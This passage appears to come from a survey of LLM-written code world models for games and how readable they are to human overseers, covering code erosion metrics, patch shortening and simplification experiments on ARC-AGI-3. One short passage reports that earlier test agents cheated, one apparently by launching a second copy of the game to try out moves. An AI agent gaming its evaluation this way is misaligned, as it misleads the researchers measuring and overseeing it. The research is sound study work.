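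The two functions also work together correctly only if other code copies the state before each move, which the listing doesn't show. The transition function changes the positions of the player and the boxes directly in the state it receives, and returns that same state. The reward function then compares the boxes before and after the move. Without a copy, it compares the same objects with themselves, and the program never awards or deducts the single points. Some other part of the system presumably makes the copy, but a reader could understand every line of the appendix and still not know whether the rewards are correct.

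The final Minigrid program has a more deceptive version of this problem. It begins with `next_state = list(state)`, which looks like a copy but makes a new list containing the same objects, so moving the agent in the new state also moves it in the old one.

The Sokoban program crashes on any action other than the four moves, so a reader can't tell whether the game has others. Like the Minigrid program, it also doesn't show which rules the agent observed, so an overseer couldn't tell, for example, whether the agent ever tried to push two boxes at once.

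The term "human-understandable" fits the transition function but somewhat overstates how readable the reward function is. Sokoban is an easy case, though, because its rules fit in a paragraph and its walls and boxes behave much as a newcomer would expect.

### Supplied abstractions above generated Python

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, combine PDDL and Python in a system called TheoryCoder. The upper layer consists of general PDDL actions such as `move_to`, `push_to` and `form_rule`. The lower layer is a Python transition function that an LLM writes from observations to predict the result of each keypress. One planner chooses a sequence of general actions, and another searches the Python model for the keypresses that carry out each action.

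This arrangement could help a reader, since the upper layer outlines what an agent can do in many different games. But Ahmed and colleagues assume that the agent has already learned these abstractions and provide them to it, so the clarity of the outline is not evidence of how clearly the LLM writes.

Their overview diagram shows a correction at the lower level in *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player pushes words together to make rules. The agent forms the rule "rock is flag". Its Python model predicts that the rock at (9, 3) will stay a rock, but in the game it becomes a flag, so the LLM receives both outcomes and revises the code. The Python in the diagram checks for exactly the words "rock is flag" and turns rocks into flags.

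Those lines are readable, but they cover only a special case. The general rule would cover any two nouns, such as "wall is rock". The diagram may well simplify the real code, but it shows that readable code can be narrow and that the narrowness is easy to see in a short fragment. Ahmed and colleagues stress that a learner can change one part of a program after a few new observations, which helps the learning algorithm directly and a human reader only indirectly.

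### PoE-World: hundreds of small programs

WorldCoder searches for one program that explains everything. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses hundreds of small programs, called programmatic experts, that each predict one aspect of the next state. The team tested the idea on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs ladders, avoids a moving skull and tries to reach a key. The system works from a list of objects with positions and velocities, not pixels, and the team had to adjust the object detector by hand for each game.

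To write experts, the system gives GPT-4o a short stretch of recorded play, such as a player touching a ladder and their vertical velocity changing to −4. It first prompts GPT-4o for four possible reasons in plain English, each about a single change, and then for one Python function per reason. Ten modules work in roughly this way and cover different kinds of behavior, such as the effects of an action, how objects move by themselves, and how objects appear or vanish.

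The paper prints three of the resulting experts. In one, a player who stands on a conveyor belt and presses nothing moves left at speed 1. In another, a player who jumps from a platform gets a vertical velocity of −6, where negative means up. The third lists seven vertical velocities for a jump to the right: −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6, 9. The player rises 17 units and falls 17, landing at the starting height. The code replays a recorded arc instead of modeling gravity, but the jump is easy to picture.

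The three printed functions are each about a dozen lines long and easy to follow, apart from a few unexplained settings such as `touch_side=3` and `touch_percent=0.6`. But all three are named `alter_player_objects`, and none has an explanatory comment, although the English reason GPT-4o wrote beforehand would make a good one. With hundreds of such functions, a reader has to open each one to find out what it covers.

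#### How the experts combine

Each expert is an ordinary function that sets a value, such as a horizontal velocity of −2. The system converts the function into probabilities, with most of the probability on that value and a little on every other value. If the function's condition doesn't hold, all values get the same probability.

For each attribute of each object, the system multiplies the probabilities together:

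p(v) = (1/Z) · p₁(v)^θ₁ · p₂(v)^θ₂ · … · pₙ(v)^θₙ

Here v is a possible value, pᵢ(v) is the probability that expert i gives it, and θᵢ is that expert's weight. Z is the sum of the products over all possible values, so dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 1. A larger weight gives an expert more influence, and a weight of 0 gives it none, because any positive number to the power of 0 is 1.

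Suppose a player's horizontal velocity can be −2, 0 or 2. Expert A gives −2 a probability of 0.8 and the other two values 0.1 each. Expert B does the same for 0. Expert A has weight 1 and expert B has weight 0.3.

| Velocity | Expert A | Expert B | B to the power 0.3 | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.401 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.935 | 0.094 | 0.17 |
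| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.050 | 0.09 |

The model therefore assigns a probability of about 74 percent to the player moving left. If only B's weight changes, from 0.3 to 2, the probability of moving left drops to 11 percent and the probability of standing still rises to 88 percent, though the code of both functions stays the same.

The prediction also depends on the number of experts. Four copies of expert B with weight 0.3 each act like one expert with weight 1.2. They outweigh A, so standing still becomes the most likely outcome, at 57 percent. Someone who read A and one copy of B and knew their weights would predict the wrong outcome without knowing about the other three copies. Each expert is readable by itself, but the prediction depends on the weights of all the experts, which no single program shows.

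The system chooses the weights that make the recorded transitions as probable as possible, with a penalty that keeps weights small, and then deletes every expert whose weight is below 0.01. It repeats this whenever new recordings arrive, so a new expert can change the weights of old ones, and therefore the model's predictions, without changing the old experts' text.

For any one situation, an overseer might need to read five functions instead of hundreds. An expert whose condition doesn't hold gives every value the same probability, so it cancels out when the system divides by Z. A tool could therefore list only the experts that apply, along with their weights. The paper prints its examples without weights, though, so its readers can't do this.

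Piriyakulkij and colleagues also designed the experts to be independent. Many models store hidden facts, such as how long the player has been falling, in a shared state, and adding a new fact may require changes to every program that reads that state. In PoE-World, each expert reads the full history of the game instead, so the system can add an expert without rewriting the others. Readers can also understand one function without knowing what the others have stored.

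#### Four constraints

Combining hundreds of rough guesses can produce impossible scenes, such as a player standing slightly inside a platform, so the system also learns hard constraints, small functions that accept or reject a predicted scene. For Montezuma's Revenge it kept four, which align the player's body with the center of a rope or ladder and the player's feet with the top of a platform or conveyor belt.

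According to the comments in the code, the player "must" align in each case, but a scene passes the formula if it satisfies at least one constraint. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this because a player climbing down a ladder can overlap with the platform the ladder is attached to, which would break the platform rule. A reader can learn that the constraints are alternatives only from the formula that combines them.

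With these four functions, the planner reached the key in five of nine attempts on the original game and four of nine on a rearranged version. Without them, it succeeded in two of nine on each. Prediction accuracy was nearly the same with or without them. Nine attempts are few, but the result suggests that a reader can't judge how important a piece of code is from its length, or even from its effect on accuracy.

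#### Results

Each run began with a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames of play, and the agent then took at most 3,000 steps of its own. The team also tested it on a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with more skulls and ladders. A Pong score is the difference in points in a game to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scores only if it collects the key.

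| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with PoE-World's planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with its planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still loses at Pong, and the neural method PPO plays it far better with enough practice. But PoE-World is the only method in the comparison that ever collected the key in Montezuma's Revenge. On 1,000 frames of random play in that game, its model predicted the complete next scene correctly only 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for WorldCoder.

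### Over 4,000 lines against under 100

For Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World's model has more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's has fewer than 100. This is the clearest published comparison of lengths, because the game, the recording and the planner were the same. Piriyakulkij and colleagues wrote their own prompts for WorldCoder because the original ones were for grid games, so the original team's version might have done somewhat better.

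The shorter program got the player's movement badly wrong. It had no working rules for platforms and ladders, and it predicted that the player could "fly" around the map. It also included a bullet-firing ability that the game doesn't have. The longer model captured how platforms and ladders limit movement.

So the program that is easier to read is wrong about the game, but its readability is still useful. Anyone who has watched a minute of the game could read the 100 lines, notice that nothing holds the player down, and reject the model. Overseers hope to do this kind of inspection, and for that purpose a short wrong program may be safer than a long one that is right more often.

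An overseer has to search the whole of the longer model to learn whether any expert covers, say, falling from a great height. If the three printed experts are typical, its 4,000 lines amount to more than 300 functions. Each of the three has a cyclomatic complexity of 5, about the same as the Sokoban function, so the longer program is harder to read because of the number of functions and the weights that connect them. Sorting the experts by object type would help, and the system already keeps a separate set for each type.

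Piriyakulkij and colleagues make only a modest claim about interpretability. While speculating that software testing methods could help an agent explore, they write that such a model "exposes an interpretable interface for describing beliefs about how the world works". They also display the learned models on a website, so readers can see more than the three printed experts.

OneLife, another system from 2025, also uses probabilities to combine many small rules, but it gives each rule an explicit precondition and effect, much as PDDL does. Only rules whose preconditions hold contribute to a prediction. This makes little mathematical difference to a single prediction, because inactive experts in PoE-World cancel out anyway. But a reader of OneLife can find each precondition in a fixed place, whereas a reader of PoE-World has to look for it in nested loops and `if` statements. When several rules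 apply at once, readers of either system still have to know how the rules combine.

### Chosen examples and missing counts

Researchers chose to publish all of these examples. PoE-World prints only three of its hundreds of experts in a table, and its team had every reason to pick tidy ones. Guan and colleagues avoided this problem by listing all 41 actions along with the annotators' corrections. Tang and colleagues printed whole programs, so readers can find the leftover code and the crash in the Minigrid program.

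Their Minigrid appendix also comes closest among these papers to showing how a program grows, with excerpts from successive versions during one run. The first version has small helper functions for turning, but the next few write the rules for moving, picking up, dropping and toggling directly into the transition function. The final version has a separate helper function for each kind of action, such as `update_position` and `toggle_door`. The layout improved, but the wrong guess about where the agent picks up items remained. The final version also treats lava as an obstacle, like a wall, which a reader who knows Minigrid can recognize as an error from one line. In Minigrid an agent can walk into lava, which ends the episode, but the error had no effect in this run because the game contains no lava.

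The published figures on length are hard to compare because Wang and colleagues count lines and tokens, Guan and colleagues count parameters and conditions, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues give round numbers of lines. Line counts also depend on style, since nearly a third of the lines in the ByteSized32 examples are comments. None of these papers reports cyclomatic complexity, so the values of 4 and 5 above come from counting branches in the printed code by hand.

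Tests with readers are even rarer. The annotators who corrected the PDDL models are the only people in these studies whose success at finding errors was measured, and PDDL is far more restrictive than Python. The judgment that the Python programs are understandable comes from the people who built the systems, who already knew the games and had designed the prompts.

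## Measurements of code that is patched again and again

Most published world models are final versions, which show little about how a program changes while a language model keeps repairing it. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in ordinary software in *SlopCodeBench*. They had coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files and run commands, extend their own programs step by step, and they analyzed the code after every step.

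### Thirty-six problems in 196 steps

The 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint the agent receives new requirements and the files it left at the previous one, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code alone what it did before. The requirements describe only what a user types and what the program should return, and the agent never sees the tests. It chooses the internal structure of the code and has to build on it at later checkpoints.

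In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find text in Python files. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and later ones add searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that wrote its Python handling straight into the main loop has to rework that code or keep adding branches, while one that kept each language's handling separate can just add a handler for each new one. An agent that learns a game is in a similar position, because each surprising observation is a new requirement for a program it wrote earlier.

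None of the fifteen models tested, which came from six providers, passed all the tests for any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of checkpoints. Tests from earlier checkpoints carry over, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. If only the tests for new requirements count, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent of checkpoints. Across all models, the share of checkpoints at which the code passed the core tests fell from 64.6 percent at the start of a problem to 35.5 percent at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled.

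### Structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues noticed that agents tend to add new logic to functions that are already complicated. Their measure of this, structural erosion, starts by giving each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC(f) is the function's cyclomatic complexity, and SLOC(f) is its number of source lines. The square root keeps length from outweighing complexity. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

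Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC > 10) / (total mass of all functions)

An invented world model has three functions. The transition function has a complexity of 8 and 36 lines, so its mass is 8 × √36 = 48. The two helper functions each have a complexity of 3 and 16 lines, so each has a mass of 3 × √16 = 12. No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0.

The agent then makes ten wrong predictions, and the LLM fixes each one by adding a branch to the transition function. The function now has 64 lines and a complexity of 18, so its mass is 18 × 8 = 144. The helpers haven't changed, so total mass is 144 + 12 + 12 = 168, and erosion is 144/168, or 0.86.

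Most of that rise comes from a single patch. After two patches the function's complexity is 10 and erosion is still 0. The third patch adds one branch, which raises the complexity to 11, and if the function then has 44 lines, erosion jumps to about 0.75. The jump is this large because the program has only three functions. Erosion changes more smoothly in larger programs, where each function holds a smaller share of the mass.

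Erosion also depends on how branches are divided among functions. If the LLM moved the ten special cases into two helpers with five each, no function would exceed a complexity of 10 and erosion would return to 0, but a reader would still have to learn all ten. A lookup table like the one for the locked-door corridor has an erosion of 0 however many entries it contains.

### Verbosity

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

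Verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

The team wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once or a loop that rebuilds a list without changing it. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. In a 200-line program with 30 wasteful lines and 50 duplicated ones, including 10 that are both, verbosity is (30 + 50 − 10)/200 = 0.35. Ten special cases written as near-copies could raise verbosity even if they are spread over enough functions to keep erosion at 0.

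### How the agents' code changed

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program whose `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the formula above, its mass grew about eighteenfold. At first the function read its command-line options with a standard Python library. By the end, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of using a shared helper function.

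The growth in verbosity came from this kind of copying. Duplication rose by 96 percent over the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3 percent. The agents wrote individual lines about as well as before but repeated more of them.

Programs written by people also get messier, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history.

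| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human projects' code. This difference in levels is more reliable than the difference in how fast erosion and verbosity grew, because a step for an agent is a new set of requirements, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled commits, which could be a day or a year. Verbosity also rose in most human projects, so the agents differ in how much duplication they accumulate.

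High verbosity isn't always a sign of careless work. Hugging Face's *transformers* library is one of the few human projects with a verbosity score above the agents' average, and it has a separate implementation for each family of models. The copies inflate the score, but someone who wants to understand one model can read its file without searching through shared code.

Erosion does not predict whether an agent will succeed at the next step either. Its correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate was −0.018, practically zero, and its correlation with that checkpoint's cost was 0.167. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. Experiments with readers are needed to find out whether such measures predict how well people understand code.

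### What prompts changed

Orlanski and colleagues compared three prompts on three GPT models. The basic prompt only told the agent to solve the task, while the other two also asked for better code. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid giant functions, long chains of conditions, deep nesting and needless comments. The other told it to plan before coding and clean up at the end.

The paper gives several sizes for the effect. The abstract says that the prompts reduced initial verbosity and erosion by "up to a third". The main text gives reductions of up to 34.8 percent for verbosity and 62.3 percent for erosion. The averages over whole runs with the anti-slop prompt are closer to the main text:

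| Model | Erosion, basic prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Verbosity, basic prompt | Verbosity, anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 (−34%) | 0.46 | 0.31 (−33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 (−45%) | 0.33 | 0.24 (−28%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 (−58%) | 0.32 | 0.21 (−36%) |

So "a third" is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because the prompt named several of the things the two measures detect, such as giant functions.

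The prompts barely affected the rate of decline. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended a run with better code than it started with. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12 percent, and the share of checkpoints that passed every test fell by 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 points with the planning prompt.

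Starting with less erosion can still help for a while. If erosion rose by 0.013 per step, GPT-5.5's code would take about twenty more steps to go from 0.21 back to 0.49. A world model would then keep most of the benefit after five repairs but might lose it after fifty.

### Why the patches are long

An agent's patch also tends to be longer than a person's patch for the same problem. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 automatic software repair systems with the developers' own patches. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from Python projects. The median system's patches changed 122 percent more lines, touched 13 percent more files and added 44 percent more cyclomatic complexity.

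Some of the extra lines are tests and scripts that a reviewer could skip. The four systems with the highest averages, all more than 1,000 percent above the developers', also left such files in their patches most often. But the median system did this in only seven of its successful patches, so leftover files don't explain the general pattern. Agentless, a system that follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting an agent choose its own, changed only 18 percent more lines than the developers.

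Systems that revise a candidate patch repeatedly produced patches that were on average 406 percent longer than the developers' patches, compared with 96 percent for the other systems. This is the most relevant of the associations because world-model agents also work by repeated revision. But it is weaker than the averages suggest. According to the effect size that Luo and colleagues report, a random patch from a system with repeated revision was longer than a random patch from the other systems only about 60 percent of the time. They also warn that these are associations, and systems that revise their patches differ from the others in many ways.

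Instructions to keep patches small seemed to make no difference. Systems with such instructions were 209 percent above the developers, compared with 191 percent for systems without them. This appears to contradict the *SlopCodeBench* results, but Luo and colleagues compared different systems, and a team may add the instruction because its patches are too long. Orlanski and colleagues changed only the prompt, not the model or the agent software, so their experiment is better evidence that prompts can help.

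Training may be another cause. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of LLM-written code, describes two ways training can encourage longer answers. When developers train a model on human preferences, they score its answers with a second model, which tends to give longer ones higher scores. GRPO, a common algorithm for training models on problems with checkable answers, has a bias that lengthens outputs, especially wrong ones. Both findings concern answers in general, and the review notes that nobody has directly studied how either mechanism affects code quality.

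Language models don't always write long programs. In *ProgramGym* (2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch, and the median rebuilt program had 0.64 times as many lines as the original. Some of the difference may come from missing features, since the agents' programs did not pass every test. An agent that developed its program in repeated rounds passed more tests and wrote more code. With one model, this raised the ratio of rebuilt to original lines from 0.58 to 0.75. Repeated revision was also associated with more code in the results on patches.

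### Shortening a patch afterwards

Luo and colleagues conclude that it is better to let a capable agent find a fix and shorten it afterwards. Their tool, RECAP, passes the finished patch to a small model that rewrites it. To create training pairs of long and short patches that do the same thing, they had an LLM add needless helpers, case-by-case checks and unrelated edits to developers' concise patches. The small model then learned to turn the long patches back into the short ones.

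Patches from four repair systems changed on average 242 percent more lines than the developers' patches, and RECAP cut this excess to 4 percent. In one example, RECAP replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks, each handling one security setting, with a single loop that did the same thing. A world model full of special cases needs this kind of edit, which replaces several cases with one rule.

Shortening patches can also break working code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger general model, shortened the patches when prompted to, but each system then solved 29 to 44 fewer problems. RECAP broke 19 to 28 working patches per system and repaired 23 to 43 that had failed, for a net change of between 4 fewer and 24 more solved problems. When Luo and colleagues kept a shortened patch only if it passed the tests, no system lost a solved problem and each solved 23 to 42 more, though the patches were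 somewhat longer than without this check.

A world-model agent could follow the same procedure with a replay check as the test. It would shorten the program, run it on all recorded actions, and go back to the old version if any prediction changed. But a shorter program could pass this check even if it had lost a correct rule for something that never happened in the recordings, such as walking into the locked door.

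Repeating the cleanup may not help much. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), the coding agents Codex and Claude Code were told to improve the same Java code repeatedly. Most of the improvement came in the first pass. Later passes added code and made classes more dependent on each other without a matching gain.

### How much of this applies to world models

The erosion measure would miss some of the problems in the published world models. The Sokoban transition function and the three printed PoE-World experts are far below the threshold of 10, so their erosion is 0. If PoE-World's other experts are similar, the whole model's erosion is also 0, despite its thousands of lines. Erosion would mainly flag programs that keep all their rules in one function, as the early versions of WorldCoder's Minigrid program did.

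Unlike most software, world models can also be finished. In *SlopCodeBench* the requirements grow at every checkpoint, but the rules of Sokoban don't change. Once the program contains the right rules, its predictions stop failing and it needs no more patches. This should limit the decline, as long as the LLM finds the general rules. If it adds a special case for each error instead, each new situation can cause another error and require another patch. Some environments also keep growing, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, where later levels can introduce new objects and rules.

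The recorded data have mixed effects. One benefit is that the agent can use them to decide when to stop, which language models judge poorly on their own. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) reports that models that repeatedly search the same code for bugs, with no record of their earlier fixes, sometimes damage correct code by "fixing" bugs that don't exist. An agent that checks its program by replaying the recorded data has no reason to change the program when all its predictions match.

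However, a replay check doesn't protect the structure of the code. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) examined cases in which an agent's code got worse during repeated patching. With three strong models, the code still ran correctly in 85 to 98 percent of these cases and had lost only structural quality. With a weaker model, MiniMax-M2.7, the code lost correctness as well in most cases. So the better the LLM, the less a replay check is likely to show about whether the structure of its program is getting worse.

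Recorded data may even speed up the decline, because a world-model agent sees the right answers and can write special cases for them. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* can't do this because they never see the tests.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* describes one way to keep such special cases visible. In one version of its ARC-AGI-3 agent, the program must reproduce each recorded screen exactly, but the agent can override individual details that it can't yet explain. Every override triggers a warning, and the prompt calls overrides "modeling debt". A person could then count the unexplained details without reading the whole program. But an agent could still put a special case in the ordinary transition code, where it would trigger no warning. The paper also cautions that matching screens exactly may lead an agent to fit incidental visual details.

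Rewriting the whole program should help more, because the LLM can reorganize the code each time instead of adding to it. WorldCoder's rewrites improved the layout of its Minigrid program, but each rewrite starts from the old version, so mistakes can carry over.

Rewriting also gets harder as a program grows, because the LLM has to reproduce every correct rule along with the changed one. Schwoebel and colleagues found that a small 7-billion-parameter model could no longer write a correct world all at once when the world had more than about eight interacting rules. Larger models can presumably handle more, but the agents in *SlopCodeBench* also shifted from rewriting to patching, changing 97 percent of the lines early in a problem but only 30 percent late in it. Rewriting therefore mainly protects short programs, which are already the easiest to read.

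### The closest study of a world model under repair

No study seems to have tracked the length or complexity of a code world model through all its repairs. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) comes closest. Its agent plays ARC-AGI-3 games and keeps a Python world model, notes in plain English, and counts of how each type of object responded to each action. With Claude Opus 4.8, it completed 20 of the 25 public games.

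Courtis and colleagues had the agent model one demanding game in four ways from the same recorded actions to find out how a program's structure affects later repairs. One version had to put all the rules in a single function, and another had to put the rules for each type of object in that type's class. The agent's normal version gave a type its own rules only where the counts supported this, and handled the rest jointly. The last version had no restrictions and no counts. The researchers then changed the game and measured how much code the agent changed, how many rounds of repair it needed and how many tokens it wrote.

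When a change affected how one existing object behaves, the normal version needed fewer edits and fewer rounds than the single function or the strict classes. When a change added new objects and relations, all the versions took about the same effort to repair, because the new rules affected several types at once. The normal version was also the most accurate on unseen situations.

The strict classes did worst on unseen situations, although a textbook might recommend dividing the code by object type. Early in a game the agent sometimes sorted objects into the wrong types, and undoing this later took a lot of work. Courtis and colleagues also found that successful models kept the rules for interacting objects together, because an effect that depends on several objects doesn't belong to any one of them. A large, complex transition function can therefore reflect how the game works, but the erosion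 measure would count it the same way as complexity added by careless patches.

These experiments measure how much work one change to a game takes, but not how the code looks after fifty changes. They cover a single game, and the LLM ran at a low reasoning setting. They suggest that written records help, because the agent needed more actions, repair rounds and tokens early in a game when it didn't have the English notes. The notes record the observations behind a rule, the explanations the agent has dropped and the questions still open, so a person reading them could see why a branch exists, which WorldCoder's programs don't show.

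Someone could probably do the missing study with existing data. The ARC-AGI-3 experiments in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* include 300 runs in which the agent had to maintain an executable model, and the generated models are in a public archive. If the archive also contains earlier versions of the models, a researcher could compute the length, erosion and verbosity of each version and compare these measures with the number of errors repaired.

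## Experiments that push agents to simplify their world models

In *SlopCodeBench*, prompts for cleaner code improved the agents' initial code but barely slowed its decline in quality. In two 2026 studies by Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, a controller program repeatedly interrupted the agent and told it to simplify its code world model. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, from May, presents the first agent of this kind. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, from July, adds that agent's features one at a time to find out which ones help.

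### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent sees a screen of 64 × 64 cells and a short list of actions, and must work out what the actions do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels usually add rules. The games are deterministic, so the same actions from the start of a level always have the same results.

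The score, relative human action efficiency, compares how many actions the agent used on each completed level with a human baseline. In the published results, an agent that finished only the first of a game's six levels scored at most 4.76 out of 100. That is 1/21 of the maximum, and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, so later levels apparently count for more. Every action in the real game can lower the score, but moves inside a world model don't count.

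Rodionov's agent is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working in a folder where it can keep files and run Python. The controller starts the game, restarts failed levels and sends fixed prompts, but contains no knowledge of any game. In the May version, the agent had to write a runnable model, check it against everything it had seen, simplify it repeatedly and plan with it. A helper program carried out the plans and stopped as soon as the real screen differed from the predicted one. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12 on average. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and averaged 41.29.

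Those scores don't show what the simplification contributed, because the agent always had all the features. Earlier experiments with stripped-down agents were unusable because some of the agents had found ways to cheat. One apparently started a second copy of the game and tried out moves there, which gave it a perfect simulator without any modeling. Rodionov closed these loopholes before the reported runs.

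### What the simplification prompts ask for

On the first level, each simplification pass is a single message. From early in the second level onward, Rodionov's controller sends four messages in a row whenever the agent hands back control, usually after it has finished or failed a level. Three of them concern the rules of the game and the last concerns the planner. The instructions come down to these:

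- remove distinctions that the evidence doesn't force
- replace case-by-case behavior with shared rules that take parameters
- move facts about single levels out of the rules and into data

Suppose the game with the locked door has a second level with a red key, and the agent has patched its program like this:

```python
if state["level"] == 1 and target == (3, 1) and not state["has_key"]:
    return next_state
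if state["level"] == 2 and target == (5, 4) and not state["has_red_key"]:
    return next_state
```

A successful pass would turn this into:

```python
DOORS = {1: (3, 1), 2: (5, 4)}

if target == DOORS[state["level"]] and not state["has_key"]:
    return next_state
```

One rule now covers both levels, and the positions of the doors are data, so a third level would need a new entry in `DOORS` instead of a new branch. The code treats the red key as an ordinary key because nothing the agent has seen shows otherwise. But if a later level contains both keys and the red door opens only with the red one, the agent will need the distinction it removed.

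Rodionov justifies the bet with the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the explanation that makes the program and the remaining unexplained observations shortest in total:

total length = length of the program + length of what it fails to explain

If a general rule takes 10 lines and leaves two observations that need a line each, the total is 12 lines. A table with 28 one-line entries also covers every observation, but it is longer, so the rule is preferable. The prompts only approximate this principle. The agent never computes a length, and the controller checks only the progress of the game, so an agent that ignored the instructions would face no direct penalty.

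The prompts require something close to readability, though they don't mention names, comments or line counts. The agent must be able to state the goal in one short sentence and the mechanics in a few, and it must keep a file of English notes, `world_model.md`, consistent with the code. This is much more than WorldCoder's request to shorten the code if it gets too long.

### Exact replay and the override hook

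A simplification pass can break a rule that worked, so the most demanding version of the July agent also has a strict replay check. It requires the program to have four functions with fixed names, which advance the game state, reconstruct the start of a level, draw the screen, and plan. The check restarts from level 1, runs every recorded attempt through the program, and compares all 4,096 cells of each predicted screen with the real one. It also checks that the program and the game agree on whether a level is over. It skips the animations between screens. OPINE-World also uses exact replay, but it compares object states rather than screens, so its model doesn't have to draw anything.

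The drawing function includes the override hook mentioned earlier, which lets the agent correct a predicted screen by hand. The hook can receive the level, attempt and step numbers, so an override can be as narrow as a patch to one step of one attempt. Rodionov forbids game logic in the hook and tells the agent that every override is a sign of a missing rule, object or hidden variable.

### Four agents, 25 games

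For the July comparison, Rodionov built four versions of the agent. All four can write and run Python and keep English notes on the game. The textual version has no other requirements. The executable version must also maintain a runnable world model and planner, which it can organize in any way. The simplification version adds the repeated prompts. The verification version adds the fixed functions, the exact replay check and the override hook.

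Each version played all 25 public games once with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at each of two levels of reasoning effort, 400 runs in total. The agents started every game with an empty folder. If any run in a set of 25 failed for technical reasons, Rodionov repeated the whole set. Difficult games take longer and are more likely to crash, so rerunning only the failed games would have raised the scores.

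The table gives the average score and, in parentheses, the millions of tokens used for all 25 games. The token counts are weighted by price, so an output token counts six times as much as a new input token.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
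| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |

Compared with the executable version, simplification lowered the score by 2.9 points in the weakest setting and raised it by 8.4, 7.2 and 3.4 points in the others. It multiplied token use by 1.7 to 2.6.

Luck plays a large part in these differences, because each agent played each game only once. The paper lists the score for every game, which gives 100 matched pairs of runs with and without simplification. The run with simplification scored higher in 50 pairs, lower in 37 and the same in 13. The average gain is 4.0 points with a standard error of about 3.2, so the true effect could be a useful gain or zero.

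Simplification did worst with GPT-5.4 at high effort. It raised the score in 15 of the 25 games, but in four games that the executable version had finished, the score fell from 94.68 to 0, from 89.57 to 5.22, from 100 to 36.49, and from 100 to 47.30. Rodionov had predicted that repeated refactoring could destabilize a world model that is only partly correct, and a weaker LLM would have more partly correct models. But in the game that fell to 0, the agent never got past level 1, where it receives only the single, lighter message. GPT-5.4 at extra high effort scored 100 on that game with simplification, so chance may explain that drop just as well.

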